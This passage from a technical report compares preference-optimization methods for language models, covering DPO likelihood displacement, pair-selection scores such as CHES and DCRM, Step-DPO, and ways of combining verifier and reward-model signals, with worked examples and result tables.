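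| *Decomposing the Delta* | Between judged qualities of the reasoning | Improved | Little in mathematics, gains in science and code |
| Pan and colleagues | Between reward model scores | Identical in the controlled test | 0.8 to 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 |
| Tsai and colleagues | Between ratings of single answers | Nearly constant | No clear trend |

Other rules define the gap relative to the scores of the answers sampled for a prompt. One rule pairs a chosen answer about two standard deviations above the mean score with a rejected one about two below. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of five answers are on average only 2.3 standard deviations apart, so the rule would rarely find a suitable pair. With 100 answers, the extremes are on average 5.0 apart, so the rule narrows the gap to about 4 and also replaces the best answer with a slightly weaker one. Pan and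 colleagues' results suggest that little will change if a developer keeps the best answer and only replaces the worst with a less extreme rejected answer. They also report that Khaki and colleagues got similar results from pairing the best answer with the worst and with a random one.

This rule has no equivalent for a verifier's verdicts. If two of eight solutions to the baker's problem are right and six are wrong, the right ones score 1.73 standard deviations above the mean and the wrong ones 0.58 below. No solution falls at either of the points the rule specifies, and all the wrong ones have the same score.

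Selecting pairs with a small implicit reward gap differs from other selection methods because that gap is the reward margin in the DPO loss. The margin is zero for every pair when training starts, so the developer must measure it with a model that has already had some preference training. A small or negative margin means that this model has not learned to separate the two answers. The DPO gradient is larger for such pairs, so selecting them concentrates the data on pairs that the loss already weights most heavily.

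Among correctness pairs with reliable labels, selecting for a small implicit margin finds errors that the model still fails to detect, such as a slip in the last step of a long solution. Among graded pairs, it also finds near ties and mislabeled pairs, for which a small margin may be appropriate. Advice to prefer small implicit margins and advice to prefer large label gaps can therefore both be sound. For example, a pair of summaries that annotators rate four points apart, but that the model still doesn't distinguish, satisfies both.

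### Substitutes for the label gap in correctness pairs

A verifier gives every correctness pair the same gap, so a developer who wants to rank such pairs needs another measure. *Decomposing the Delta* has a language model judge each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

- whether it uses the facts of the problem;
- whether its overall plan makes sense;
- whether each step follows from the one before (step coherence);
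- whether its calculations are right;
- how little of it is padding.

The score for each quality is the average of five judgments. The difference in scores between the chosen and the rejected solution replaces the label gap.

The researchers applied this to 16,500 pairs, with chosen solutions from the 32-billion-parameter s1 model and rejected ones from the 3-billion-parameter version. For each quality, they trained on the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 pairs with the largest differences. With 1,000 pairs, accuracy rose by up to 2 points on the easier mathematics tests, 2.3 on the harder ones and 0.8 on technical subjects. With 5,000, accuracy on the harder tests was within 0.65 points of the 60% reached by training on the full set. Step coherence was the most consistent criterion.

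The advantage of step coherence over the other qualities is hard to establish because the selections overlap. Of the top 1,000 pairs by step coherence, 87% were also in the top 1,000 by soundness of the plan. The comparison with the full set also does not rule out that 5,000 random pairs would have done as well, a real possibility given how little the number of pairs mattered in Tsai and colleagues' results.

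Selecting pairs for large differences in reasoning quality may also favour pairs that teach little. Suppose one wrong solution to the baker's problem divides correctly and then computes 14 × 4 = 54, while another adds 6 and 4 and subtracts the result from 84. The second is much less coherent, so its pair ranks higher, but a capable model is more likely to make the first mistake. The reward margin could correct for this by showing which errors the model already avoids. One could combine the two measures by choosing pairs that differ clearly in reasoning and that the model still fails to separate, but none of these studies tests this.

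The gap in ability between the models that wrote the answers is a substitute that needs no judge. It is the same for every pair in a set, so it can help a developer choose between sources but can't rank the pairs from a single source. A problem's pass rate would at least distinguish hard problems from easy ones, but it wouldn't help the developer choose which wrong solution to use.

Comparing reasoning quality can also produce pairs where a verifier can't. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, a judge can still mark an attempt with fewer mistakes as chosen. *Decomposing the Delta* cites work by Yao and colleagues (2025), who built such pairs and improved a model's performance on knowledge puzzles and biographies. In the four-way test, pairs of two wrong solutions brought the smallest gain in mathematics, so they are better suited to problems with no correct attempt than to replacing pairs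 that include a correct answer.

These studies use reasoning quality only to build or select pairs. Also putting it into the loss, as an offset or a weight, would be riskier because a judge's mistake would then change how far the model must separate a right solution from a wrong one.

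## Whether correctness or similar wording makes the chosen answer less likely

The case for absolute terms depends on likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answer becomes less likely during training. Yuan and colleagues linked the harm from this to the scarcity of correct answers. But correct and incorrect solutions often use similar words, so the similar wording may be the cause of the drop. The DPO loss does not depend on whether a pair is correct-or-incorrect or graded, so correctness can affect the chosen answer's probability only through the wording of the two answers.

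### Two solutions that differ in one number

Suppose the chosen answer to the baker's problem is "84 ÷ 6 = 14 bags. 14 × 4 = 56. She takes 56 euros." The rejected answer is the same text with 54 in place of 56.

Both answers are identical up to the second equals sign, so the terms for that opening cancel in the DPO loss. *TAB-PO* (2026), which studies structured outputs that differ in a few critical tokens, points out that the gradients also cancel exactly. DPO therefore does nothing to restore the shared opening if other updates make it less likely. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) masks the shared opening out of the loss to concentrate training on the difference. The mask changes nothing in plain DPO, where those terms already cancel, but it would matter in a loss that has an absolute term or divides by length.

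At the next token, DPO pushes the probabilities of 56 and 54 apart. The words "She takes" and "euros" then follow different numbers in the two answers, so their terms no longer cancel exactly. DPO raises the probability of these words in one context and lowers it in a nearly identical one, so part of the update goes to words that don't decide whether the answer is right.

If the model could adjust each token's score separately, training would always make 56 more likely. In practice, the model summarises the text so far in a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, and scores each token by multiplying that list with the token's own vector. To raise 56's score relative to 54's, training moves the hidden embedding in the direction of 56's vector minus 54's. This also raises the score of any other token whose vector points that way. The table shows an invented case with two-number vectors,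 in which the difference is (3, 1) − (3, 2) = (0, −1) and the hidden embedding moves half a unit in that direction.

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | (3, 1) | −0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 54 | (3, 2) | −1 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 60 | (1, −4) | +2 | 0.10 | 0.61 |

The probability of the correct number, 56, halves, but 56 is now 3.3 times as likely as 54, up from twice as likely, so the reward margin has grown and the loss has fallen. Most of the probability has gone to 60, which appears in neither answer. Real training also adjusts the token vectors, which raises the probability of 56, so whether 56 ends up more or less likely depends on which effect is stronger.

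The same reasoning applies to whole answers. Let g(chosen) and g(rejected) be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, that is, the directions in which the parameters would have to move to raise each answer fastest. A small DPO step on one pair changes the log-probabilities in proportion to

chosen: |g(chosen)|² − g(chosen) · g(rejected)

rejected: g(chosen) · g(rejected) − |g(rejected)|²

A pair makes its own chosen answer less likely only if the dot product of the two gradients, which measures their overlap, exceeds the squared length of the chosen answer's gradient. That is possible only when the rejected answer's gradient is longer, for instance because that answer is longer or was less likely to begin with. If the two gradients have equal length and almost coincide, the chosen answer's probability hardly changes. Similar wording alone therefore does not lower that probability, though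 training on other pairs can still lower it.

The pairs in *ChainPrune*, which favor short reasoning over long, have this imbalance. In one pair, both solutions to an exponential equation use the same mathematical steps.

Training on a single pair doesn't always make the chosen answer less likely. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one gradient step on one pair raised the probability of the chosen answer and of others with a similar meaning, lowered that of the rejected answer, and left unrelated answers almost unchanged. With many pairs, this spillover between similar answers could make a chosen answer less likely, because lowering the probability of one rejected answer may also lower that of a similar answer that another pair marks as chosen.

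According to *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the probability the rejected answer loses goes mainly to the chosen answer if the chosen answer was already more probable than its other competitors and has a favourable gradient. *Rethinking DPO* adds that the logarithm gives more weight to changes in the rejected answer's probability. Cutting that probability from 1% to 0.1% widens the margin as much as raising the chosen answer's from 10% to 100%.

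### The CHES score and its tests

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, turned this analysis into a score for each pair, called centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Add up the model's hidden embeddings over all positions in the chosen answer to get a vector C, and do the same for the rejected answer to get R. Then

CHES = C · R − C · C

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. In the exact theory, each product of two hidden embeddings has its own coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that most of these coefficients were positive and set them all to one.

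The score depends strongly on length. If C = (4, 2) and R = (6, 3), CHES is 30 − 20 = 10. If R = (2, 1), it is 10 − 20 = −10, although R points in the same direction in both cases. High-scoring pairs in their data often had a rejected answer longer than the chosen one. A length-normalised version replaces the sums with per-token averages. Two identical answers score zero in both versions, and training on such a pair with DPO has no effect.

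Razin and colleagues first showed displacement with one-token answers. They fine-tuned three models to say whether they agreed with a statement, then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Words of a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
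| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

In every row, other spellings of the preferred word, such as "yes" without a capital or "Yes" after a space, gained probability. When the two words had opposite meanings, only these spellings gained much probability, so even a fall in the preferred word's probability to 0.03 was harmless. But some of the probability went to the opposite answer when the two words had similar meanings.

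To test CHES on longer texts, the researchers used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback and in AlpacaFarm, another preference dataset. They took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking, from lowest score to highest, and ran DPO on each group separately. In UltraFeedback, higher-scoring groups produced more displacement in every model. Training on the lowest-scoring pairs raised the probability of their chosen answers, while training on the highest-scoring pairs lowered it severely.

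Edit distance, the number of token changes needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict displacement. Pal and colleagues (2024) had suggested that pairs with a small edit distance cause it, but when Razin and colleagues ranked pairs this way, the chosen answers gained probability in almost every group. Edit distance ignores how the model represents words, so "No" and "Never" count as entirely different. It also stays the same when the chosen and rejected answers are swapped, whereas in the theory swapping them changes the result. However, both datasets consist of general instructions, where near-copies with one wrong number are probably rare, so the test is stronger evidence about chat data than about correctness pairs.

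### A safety test in which most pairs were graded

Razin and colleagues also trained models to refuse unsafe requests, using prompts from the test set SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two answers per prompt. A judge model ranked refusals above compliance, and a reward model ranked two answers of the same type. In more than 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals.

Training on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Pairs of two refusals, or of two compliant answers, tended to have higher length-normalised CHES scores than pairs with one of each. Training on either kind of same-type pair alone also lowered the refusal rate.

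Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a likelihood term and training on the full data also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but the problem returned when more were kept. The comparison didn't include training on a random 5% of pairs, so shorter training may explain part of why the drop was prevented, though it wouldn't explain the rise in refusal rates.

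The important result for the debate about correctness is that displacement was worst in graded pairs, such as two refusals, and not in pairs that differ in kind, such as a refusal and a compliant answer. The harm was severe even though many different refusals would have been acceptable, so having many good answers does not guarantee that the probability lost by the chosen answer will go to one of them.

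### DPO-Positive and DPO-Shift

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive for pairs with a small edit distance. It subtracts a penalty whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely than under the reference model:

loss = −log σ(reward margin − λ × max(0, −r(chosen)))

Here r(chosen) is the chosen answer's implicit reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the baker's right solution has a reward of −0.1 and the wrong one −0.6. The margin is 0.5, and DPO's loss is 0.47. With λ = 5 the penalty is also 0.5, which raises the loss to 0.69. The loss then pushes the chosen reward up six times as hard as it pushes the rejected reward down. Once the chosen reward is above zero, the loss is identical to DPO's. The penalty therefore stops the chosen answer from becoming less likely, but unlike the likelihood term in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, it doesn't reward further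 imitation of the chosen text.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, weaken the push on the rejected answer instead:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − f × r(rejected)), with f between 0 and 1

They prove that, compared with DPO, one step of this loss changes the chosen log-probability by (1 − f) times a quantity with the same sign as the overlap of the two gradients. The overlap was positive for 71.4% of UltraFeedback's test pairs, so lowering f usually raises the chosen log-probability, but it usually also narrows the reward margin. Raising f to 1.05 soon made a Llama model produce unreadable text.

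Yang and colleagues attribute the drop in the chosen answer's likelihood to similarity between the chosen and rejected answers, and they quote pairs from UltraFeedback. In one, the chosen answer is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the rejected answer leaves out "the protagonist". These pairs are graded, so similar wording isn't limited to correct-or-incorrect pairs.

The chat results give little evidence that output is better when the chosen answer is more probable. The table gives MT-Bench scores out of 10 for some of the 16 settings tested.

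| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| f = 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| f = 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| f = 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| f rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

Seven of the 16 settings beat DPO on the Llama model and three did on the Qwen model, about what noise around a small effect might produce. The smallest f raised the chosen answers' probability most and did worst. DPO lowered that probability a great deal. Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability, was 19.0 on held-out chosen answers after DPO and 4.5 with f = 0.95. On average, each token of those answers was about a quarter as probable after DPO as with f = 0.95, yet DPO's MT-Bench scores were as good. DPO-Shift with f near 1 won consistently in a separate comparison, but the judge model there also considered closeness to the dataset's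 reference answer, which favours a method designed to keep the chosen text likely.

*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) helps explain why such a large fall can do so little damage. Its analysis of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct traces a significant part of the displacement to a few outlier tokens whose probability drops sharply. One unlikely word can lower the log-probability of a whole answer even though the model still produces a version of that answer without the word.

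### Pairs that are close in form and far apart in quality

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, recommend pairs that are as close as possible for a given difference in quality. Their distance-calibrated reward margin is

DCRM = (σ(label gap) − 0.5) ÷ (edit distance + log-probability difference + 1)

The reward margin is what this report calls a label gap, because a separate reward model supplies it. The log-probability difference is the absolute difference between the two answers' log-probabilities under the reference model. The score is high when one answer is much better than the other but otherwise similar to it. With a label gap of 1 and a log-probability difference of 2, the score is 0.046 for two edits and 0.007 for 30.

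They collected several answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and compared two ways of choosing a pair from those answers. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which scored 14.2% before training.

| Source of answers | Selection | Edit distance | Log-probability difference | Label gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Largest gap | 434 | 120 | 0.042 | 22.8% |
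| The model itself | Highest DCRM | 356 | 64 | 0.036 | 24.8% |
| Two other models | Largest gap | 495 | 270 | 0.038 | 21.7% |
| Two other models | Highest DCRM | 374 | 135 | 0.032 | 24.5% |

Selecting by DCRM reduced the label gap somewhat but still improved the win rate by two to three points. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gains in the same comparisons were only 0.1 and 0.6 points. Across the datasets, the correlation between average DCRM and improvement was 0.59 for AlpacaEval but 0.20 for MT-Bench.

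Selecting pairs for closeness alone worked poorly. When Huang and Goyal dropped the label gap from their DCRM score and took the closest pairs, Llama-2-7B-Chat reached 14.8%, against 22.4% with the full score. This agrees with what Razin and colleagues found when they trained on pairs of refusals. DCRM would rank most of those pairs low, because two refusals usually differ little in quality.

The two scores also measure different kinds of similarity. DCRM uses edit distance, which compares the wording, and the difference between the answers' log-probabilities under the reference model. CHES compares the model's internal representations and rises when the rejected answer is longer. A long rejected answer beside a short chosen one does badly on both scores, since it needs many edits and usually has a much lower log-probability. By penalising such pairs, DCRM may remove part of the imbalance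 that lets the chosen answer's probability fall. Leaving edit distance out of the formula slightly raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's win rate, to 24.0%, so similar wording may not be the useful part.

The two studies also measured different outcomes. Razin and colleagues tracked the chosen answer's probability and the refusal rate, while Huang and Goyal tracked the quality of chat replies. Training on close pairs could make the chosen answer less likely and still improve the replies. The studies' advice conflicts only for pairs whose answers have nearly the same words but differ greatly in quality, such as the baker's solutions that end in 56 and 54. Neither group trained a model on a set of such pairs.

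### How Step-DPO isolates the first wrong step

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, built pairs of this type deliberately, to spare the correct steps that open most wrong solutions. Their method has three stages:

1. The model solves problems in numbered steps, and the developers keep the solutions whose final answer is wrong.
2. A person or GPT-4 checks each solution in order and marks the first wrong step.
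3. The model writes new continuations from the last correct step, which supply a correct next step.

The correct opening then becomes part of the prompt, and the DPO loss compares only the correct next step with the wrong one. For the baker's problem, the prompt would include "84 ÷ 6 = 14 bags", the chosen step would be "14 × 4 = 56" and the rejected step "14 × 4 = 54".

Moving the shared opening into the prompt doesn't by itself change the loss, because the terms for those shared tokens cancel in ordinary DPO. The gain must come from making the answers branch at the error and ignoring the text after it. Ordinary pairs often branch much earlier than the error. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) examined 512 failed attempts at problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. They shared a median of 58 opening tokens with another attempt from the same group, and none with a reference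 solution.

Lai and colleagues collected about 10,000 such pairs. Training on them for fewer than 500 steps raised accuracy on MATH by nearly 3 points for models with over 70 billion parameters. Reasoning steps written by the model itself worked better than those written by people or GPT-4. Under ordinary DPO, the reward margin levelled off early and the model ranked held-out pairs poorly. So training on very similar correct and incorrect texts can work well, at least when each is about one reasoning step long. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) extends the loss from the first wrong step to every step, with a reward for each.

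*Cliff Tokens* (2026) shows a limit to this precision in newer models. It trained Qwen3-0.6B and two Llama models with DPO on the individual tokens that trigger a failure, then measured how likely such tokens were in other solutions. Every version of the training made the harmful token less likely where the model had been uncertain, but none changed the token's probability by more than a quarter of a percentage point where the model had put it at 99.9%. Lowering that probability to 50% would take a drop of 6.9 in log-odds.

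### The studies in a two-by-two table

Few of these studies measured similarity in the same way, so the table places them by how they made their pairs.

| | Similar answers | Dissimilar answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness pairs | Lai and colleagues: accuracy rose. Lin and Han, with minimally edited solutions: under DPO, the chosen reward stopped growing. *Hierarchical Error Checklists*, with commands that often differ in one value: DPO did worse than KTO. | Yuan and colleagues, with answers from different models: the chosen reward fell below zero in Eurus-7B. Huang and Goyal, with human solutions over the model's own: accuracy fell. |
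| Graded pairs | Razin and colleagues, with two refusals: refusal rates fell. *ChainPrune*, with short over long solutions: reasoning declined. | Razin and colleagues, with low-CHES pairs from UltraFeedback: the chosen answers gained probability. Huang and Goyal, with pairs from two models: smaller gains in chat than with closer pairs. |

The human solutions in the top right cell come from a small GSM8K experiment in which Huang and Goyal trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to prefer about 6,700 human solutions to its own. Accuracy fell from 23.9% to 18.2%, and the model began to repeat sentences full of meaningless calculations. The human solutions contained more digits than the model's, and the model had learned to write digits. Nobody checked whether the rejected solutions were wrong, but at that starting accuracy most must have been. The failure came from an irrelevant difference in style, which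 pairs with more similar wording would have reduced.

Displacement and loss of accuracy occur in both rows and both columns of the table, so neither correctness nor similar wording explains every case. Near-identical texts probably did not cause the Eurus result, though its training mixture also contained graded pairs.

The largest gap in the evidence is on correct-or-incorrect pairs whose two answers are worded similarly. Step-DPO reports accuracy and reward margins, and Lin and Han report rewards, but neither compares similar with dissimilar wrong answers to the same problems. A direct test would pair each correct solution once with a copy containing one wrong number and once with a wrong solution in different words. It would build graded pairs in the same two ways, match the lengths, and train on all four sets with the same loss. The CHES score would also need testing on such pairs and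 on newer models, since Razin and colleagues used general preference data and models from 2024.

### When a fall in the chosen answer does harm

Whether a fall in the chosen answer's probability harms the output depends on which answers become more likely instead. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the probability goes to equally good answers and catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones. A move from "Yes" to "yes" in their one-token experiment was benign, while the refusal experiment shows the catastrophic case. In Pang, Yuan and colleagues' GSM8K run with plain DPO, accuracy rose even though the chosen solutions lost probability.

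The reward curves track only the two answers in each pair, so a developer needs fresh samples to distinguish these cases. For correctness pairs, the developer can sample new answers to the training problems and run the verifier on them. If the pass rate holds while the chosen answers lose probability, that probability has gone to other correct solutions. For refusals, a classifier can count how often the model still refuses. For graded pairs, a judge has to compare new answers with the old ones, which makes a small loss of quality harder to detect.

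## Choosing losses and weights when a training set contains both kinds of pair

When a training set mixes mathematics with chat, the developer needs a rule for ordering answers before choosing a loss. Two answers can differ in both correctness and quality, and a developer who adds the two scores may mark a wrong answer as chosen.

### How a summed score can put a wrong answer first

Suppose a verifier marks each of four solutions to the baker's problem correct (1) or incorrect (0), and a judge rates each one's clarity from 1 to 5.

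| Solution | Verdict | Clarity | Sum | Rank by sum | Rank by correctness, then clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neatly explained, 56 euros | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Neatly explained, 64 euros | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Bare calculation, 56 euros | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Muddled, 64 euros | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 4 |

The sum puts the neat wrong solution one point above the bare right one, so a pair built from those two would train the model towards 84 ÷ 6 = 16. Multiplying the verdict by a weight above 2 corrects the order here. Any weight above 4, the gap between the highest and lowest possible clarity ratings, puts right answers first whatever their ratings. Ranking by correctness first therefore gives the same order as a sum with a large enough weight. A reward model's scores have no fixed range, though, so no single weight guarantees this order when they replace the ratings.

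A large weight corrects the order but not the label gaps. With a weight of 5, the bare right solution scores 3 points above the neat wrong one and 6 above the muddled wrong one. An offset taken from these gaps would push less on the more convincing mistake, as happens with scores based on the share of tests passed. Label gaps should therefore come only from pairs of answers with the same verdict.

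### The hard-gate experiment

Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, trained models on pairs from both kinds of ranking. In their main task, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model generates engine designs. A design is on target if it is feasible, which covers printability and fit, and its mass is close to a budget. Learned scores estimate the two properties. One ranking orders designs by the sum of these scores. The other, a hard gate, puts every design that fails a feasibility threshold at the bottom and orders the rest by how close they are to the mass budget.

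The model wrote 16 designs for each of 1,000 requirements. For each requirement, each rule paired the four designs it ranked highest with the four it ranked lowest, giving 4,000 pairs per rule. Every rule used the same DPO recipe. In the table, the feasibility contrast is how much more often the chosen designs are feasible than the rejected ones, and the mass contrast is how much smaller their mass error is, on a log scale. The last two columns give the share of single designs on target and the share of requirements met when the same selector picks from 16 designs.

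| Ranking | Feasibility contrast | Mass contrast | Pairs shared with the gate | On target, one design | On target, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.64 | 0.11 | 10% | 0.134 | 0.596 |
| Sum, feasibility weighted 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 15% | 0.312 | 0.770 |
| Sum, feasibility weighted 0.005 | 0.13 | 0.82 | 21% | 0.258 | 0.571 |
| Hard gate | 0.48 | 0.63 | 100% | 0.311 | 0.758 |

The gate more than doubled the success rate of the plain sum. In the plain sum, the feasibility score had the larger spread, so it determined most of the ranking and the model learned little about mass from the pairs. The problem was different in the baker's example, where clarity outweighed correctness, but in both cases the score with the widest spread dominates the sum, whichever property it measures.

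The second row shows that a sum can match the gate if its weight is right. The two rules reached equal results even though only 15% of the pairs were the same. The right weight is hard to find. A search for the weight that picked the best single design gave 0.005, and training on the pairs it selected did worse than the gate. Cieślak and Łubiński also tried to choose the weight without reference to a gate, by balancing the two contrasts. On programs that process heart signals within time and memory limits, the balanced weight did not match the gate for any of three model families. The gap was clearest with Phi, where best-of-16 success was 19 points lower.

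The gate kept its advantage with a 7-billion-parameter model, raising the success rate of single designs by a factor of 1.8. The advantage almost disappeared in online GRPO, where the model trained on the scores directly. There, 8.6% of designs were on target with a summed reward, compared with 8.9% with a softened version of the gate.

On GSM8K, the difference disappeared for DPO too. An answer was on target if it was correct and had its result in a box. Single answers were on target 64.7% of the time after training on summed pairs and 64.2% after training on gated pairs. The two rules had produced nearly equivalent data, with about 52% of the chosen answers and 8% of the rejected ones on target under either rule. A developer can make this comparison before training, and if two rules build the same pairs, the choice between them doesn't matter.

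### Grading answers within the verifier's groups

The same ordering can serve as a reward. HERO, a method from Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, first divides the sampled answers to a prompt by the verifier's verdict. Within each group, it places the lowest reward-model score at 0 and the highest at 1, with the others in proportion. If v is an answer's place on that scale, its reward is

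wrong answer: −a + 2a × v

right answer: (1 − b) + 2b × v

Here a and b set how far the reward model can move the reward for each kind of answer. With both at 0.05, wrong answers get between −0.05 and 0.05 and right answers between 0.95 and 1.05, so the neat wrong solution to the baker's problem always scores lower than the bare right one. The rewards also vary when all the answers in a group have the same verdict, so GRPO can learn from groups that would otherwise give it no signal.

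The limit on the reward model is weaker than it appears in such groups. If GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, it scales ranges of 0.1 and 0.4 to the same advantages, and the update depends only on the reward model. HERO also multiplies each prompt's rewards by a weight between 0.5 and 2 that increases with the variation in the reward model's scores. Dividing by the standard deviation would cancel this weight too, so the weight has an effect only in a version of GRPO that omits the division.

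Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 mathematics problems at a time. Each cell below gives the average accuracy first on four tests with easily checked answers, then on two tests whose answers are hard to check automatically.

| Training problems | Verifier only | Reward model only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 58.3 / 57.1 | 56.4 / 54.6 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 47.4 / 54.2 | 55.1 / 53.7 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
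| Half of each | 56.1 / 58.9 | 55.1 / 54.0 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

Grading the wrong answers mattered more than grading the right ones. When right answers all received the same reward, grading the wrong answers still added 2 points on the easily checked tests and about 6 on hard-to-check problems. A reward model ten times larger brought no clear improvement.

Some of the benefit may come from the reward model offsetting the verifier's errors. On 750 answers to problems chosen for being hard to check, the best rule-based verifier passed no wrong answers but failed 32% of the right ones. About half the answers were right, so roughly a quarter of those it failed were correct. A reward model that scores these answers highly restores a little of the credit they lost. In preference pairs, the same kind of error puts a correct answer on the rejected side.

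### Pairs that differ only in style

In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) study preference pairs in which the rejected answer is correct. They train a model on new documents, then build preference pairs to help it recall what it has learned. The chosen answer follows a reference answer, and the rejected one is the model's own reply to the same question. When the model already knows much of the material, most of the rejected replies are correct. DPO then suppresses correct knowledge because the replies differ from the reference in wording or length.

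Their method, SD-DPO, has a judge model decide whether each rejected answer is factually correct. With m for the reward margin and f for the share of pairs whose rejected answer is wrong, the loss is

rejected answer wrong: −log σ(m)

rejected answer right: −w log σ(−m), with w = f ÷ (1 − f)

The second line reverses the preference, so the model learns to favour its own correct answer over the reference answer. The weight w balances the two groups. Among 300 pairs with 100 wrong rejected answers, f is one third and w is 0.5. If every pair differs in style by the same amount, the 100 ordinary pairs push the model towards the reference style by 100 units, and the 200 reversed pairs push it back by 200 × 0.5 = 100, leaving only the factual signal. Yamamoto and Kawahara prove this cancellation for the average gradient at the first step. It depends on all pairs having the same style difference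 and on training staying close to the starting point.

The loss they trained with also gives more weight to pairs on which the judge's score is clear-cut, and it adds a penalty if a correct rejected answer becomes less likely than under the reference model. It leaves out the token that ends an answer, because the reference answers all close in the same way and reversing most of the pairs had made early versions unable to stop.

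The first test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. About two thirds of the rejected answers in the 52,582 pairs were correct. SamPO, a rival method, compares equal numbers of tokens from both answers to remove the effect of length. All the runs in the table used the same learning rate and no filtering, and each score comes from the run's best checkpoint.

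| Training | Accuracy on QuALITY |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.2% |
| DPO | 56.0% |
| IPO | 55.7% |
| KTO | 56.1% |
| SamPO | 57.3% |
| SD-DPO | 59.2% |

SD-DPO averaged 58.6% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.75 points, so its lead over SamPO is uncertain. Yamamoto and Kawahara compare the 59.2% with 55.8% for a run without reversed pairs, but this overstates the contribution of the reversal because that run used twice the learning rate. At the same higher rate, the full method reached 56.6%, only 0.8 points more.

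The results are much clearer on AToKE, which tests facts that change over time, such as which club a footballer played for in a given year. On one base model, where 85% of the rejected answers were correct, accuracy was 88.5% before preference training, 73.8% after DPO and 98.2% after SD-DPO. DPO also lowered accuracy on two other base models, by 36 points where 87% of the rejected answers were correct and by about 1 point where 27% were. Each result comes from a single run.

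The method depends heavily on its judge. On the multiple-choice pairs from QuALITY, a judge given only the two answers marked about 11% of the rejected ones wrong, while a judge also given the story and using a stricter score marked 33% wrong. The weight w would be 0.12 in the first case and 0.49 in the second.

### Close pairs and supervised training

MixDPO, the method in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, changes the loss for graded pairs with a small label gap. Before proposing it, Pang and colleagues split UltraFeedback into three subsets by label gap, drew 5,000 pairs from each and ran DPO on each sample. As the gap shrank, the loss fell more slowly, the reward margins got smaller and the chat results got worse.

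DPO never receives the label gap, so any separation in the reward margins must come from the texts and the order of the labels. Close pairs may have smaller margins because more of their labels conflict, or because more of their answers are hard for the model to tell apart.

MixDPO sorts the pairs from the largest gap to the smallest. It runs DPO on those with a gap of at least 0.5, then fine-tunes the model on the chosen answers of the remaining 7,387 pairs. The results below come from Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

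| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.7% | 10.2% | 3.9% | 4.82 |
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 6.17 |

MixDPO led on two of the benchmarks and trailed DPO on Arena-Hard. With Mistral-7B, it led on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench and was level with DPO on Arena-Hard. The DPO models were public releases from another group, so differences in training could account for some of the gap. MixDPO's raw win rate on Llama is 22 points higher than its length-controlled win rate, compared with 7 points for DPO. This suggests that length still helped MixDPO, although Pang and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning stage counteracts overlong answers.

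The method is sensitive to how many pairs go to fine-tuning, and to which ones. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 lowered the length-controlled win rate to 6.5%, and raising it to 1.5 lowered the rate to 3.8%, about where the model had started. Replacing the closest tenth of the pairs with the next closest tenth lowered the win rate to 8.7%. Adding a likelihood term to DPO on every pair gave a win rate of only 4.3%, further evidence against using that term for graded chat data.

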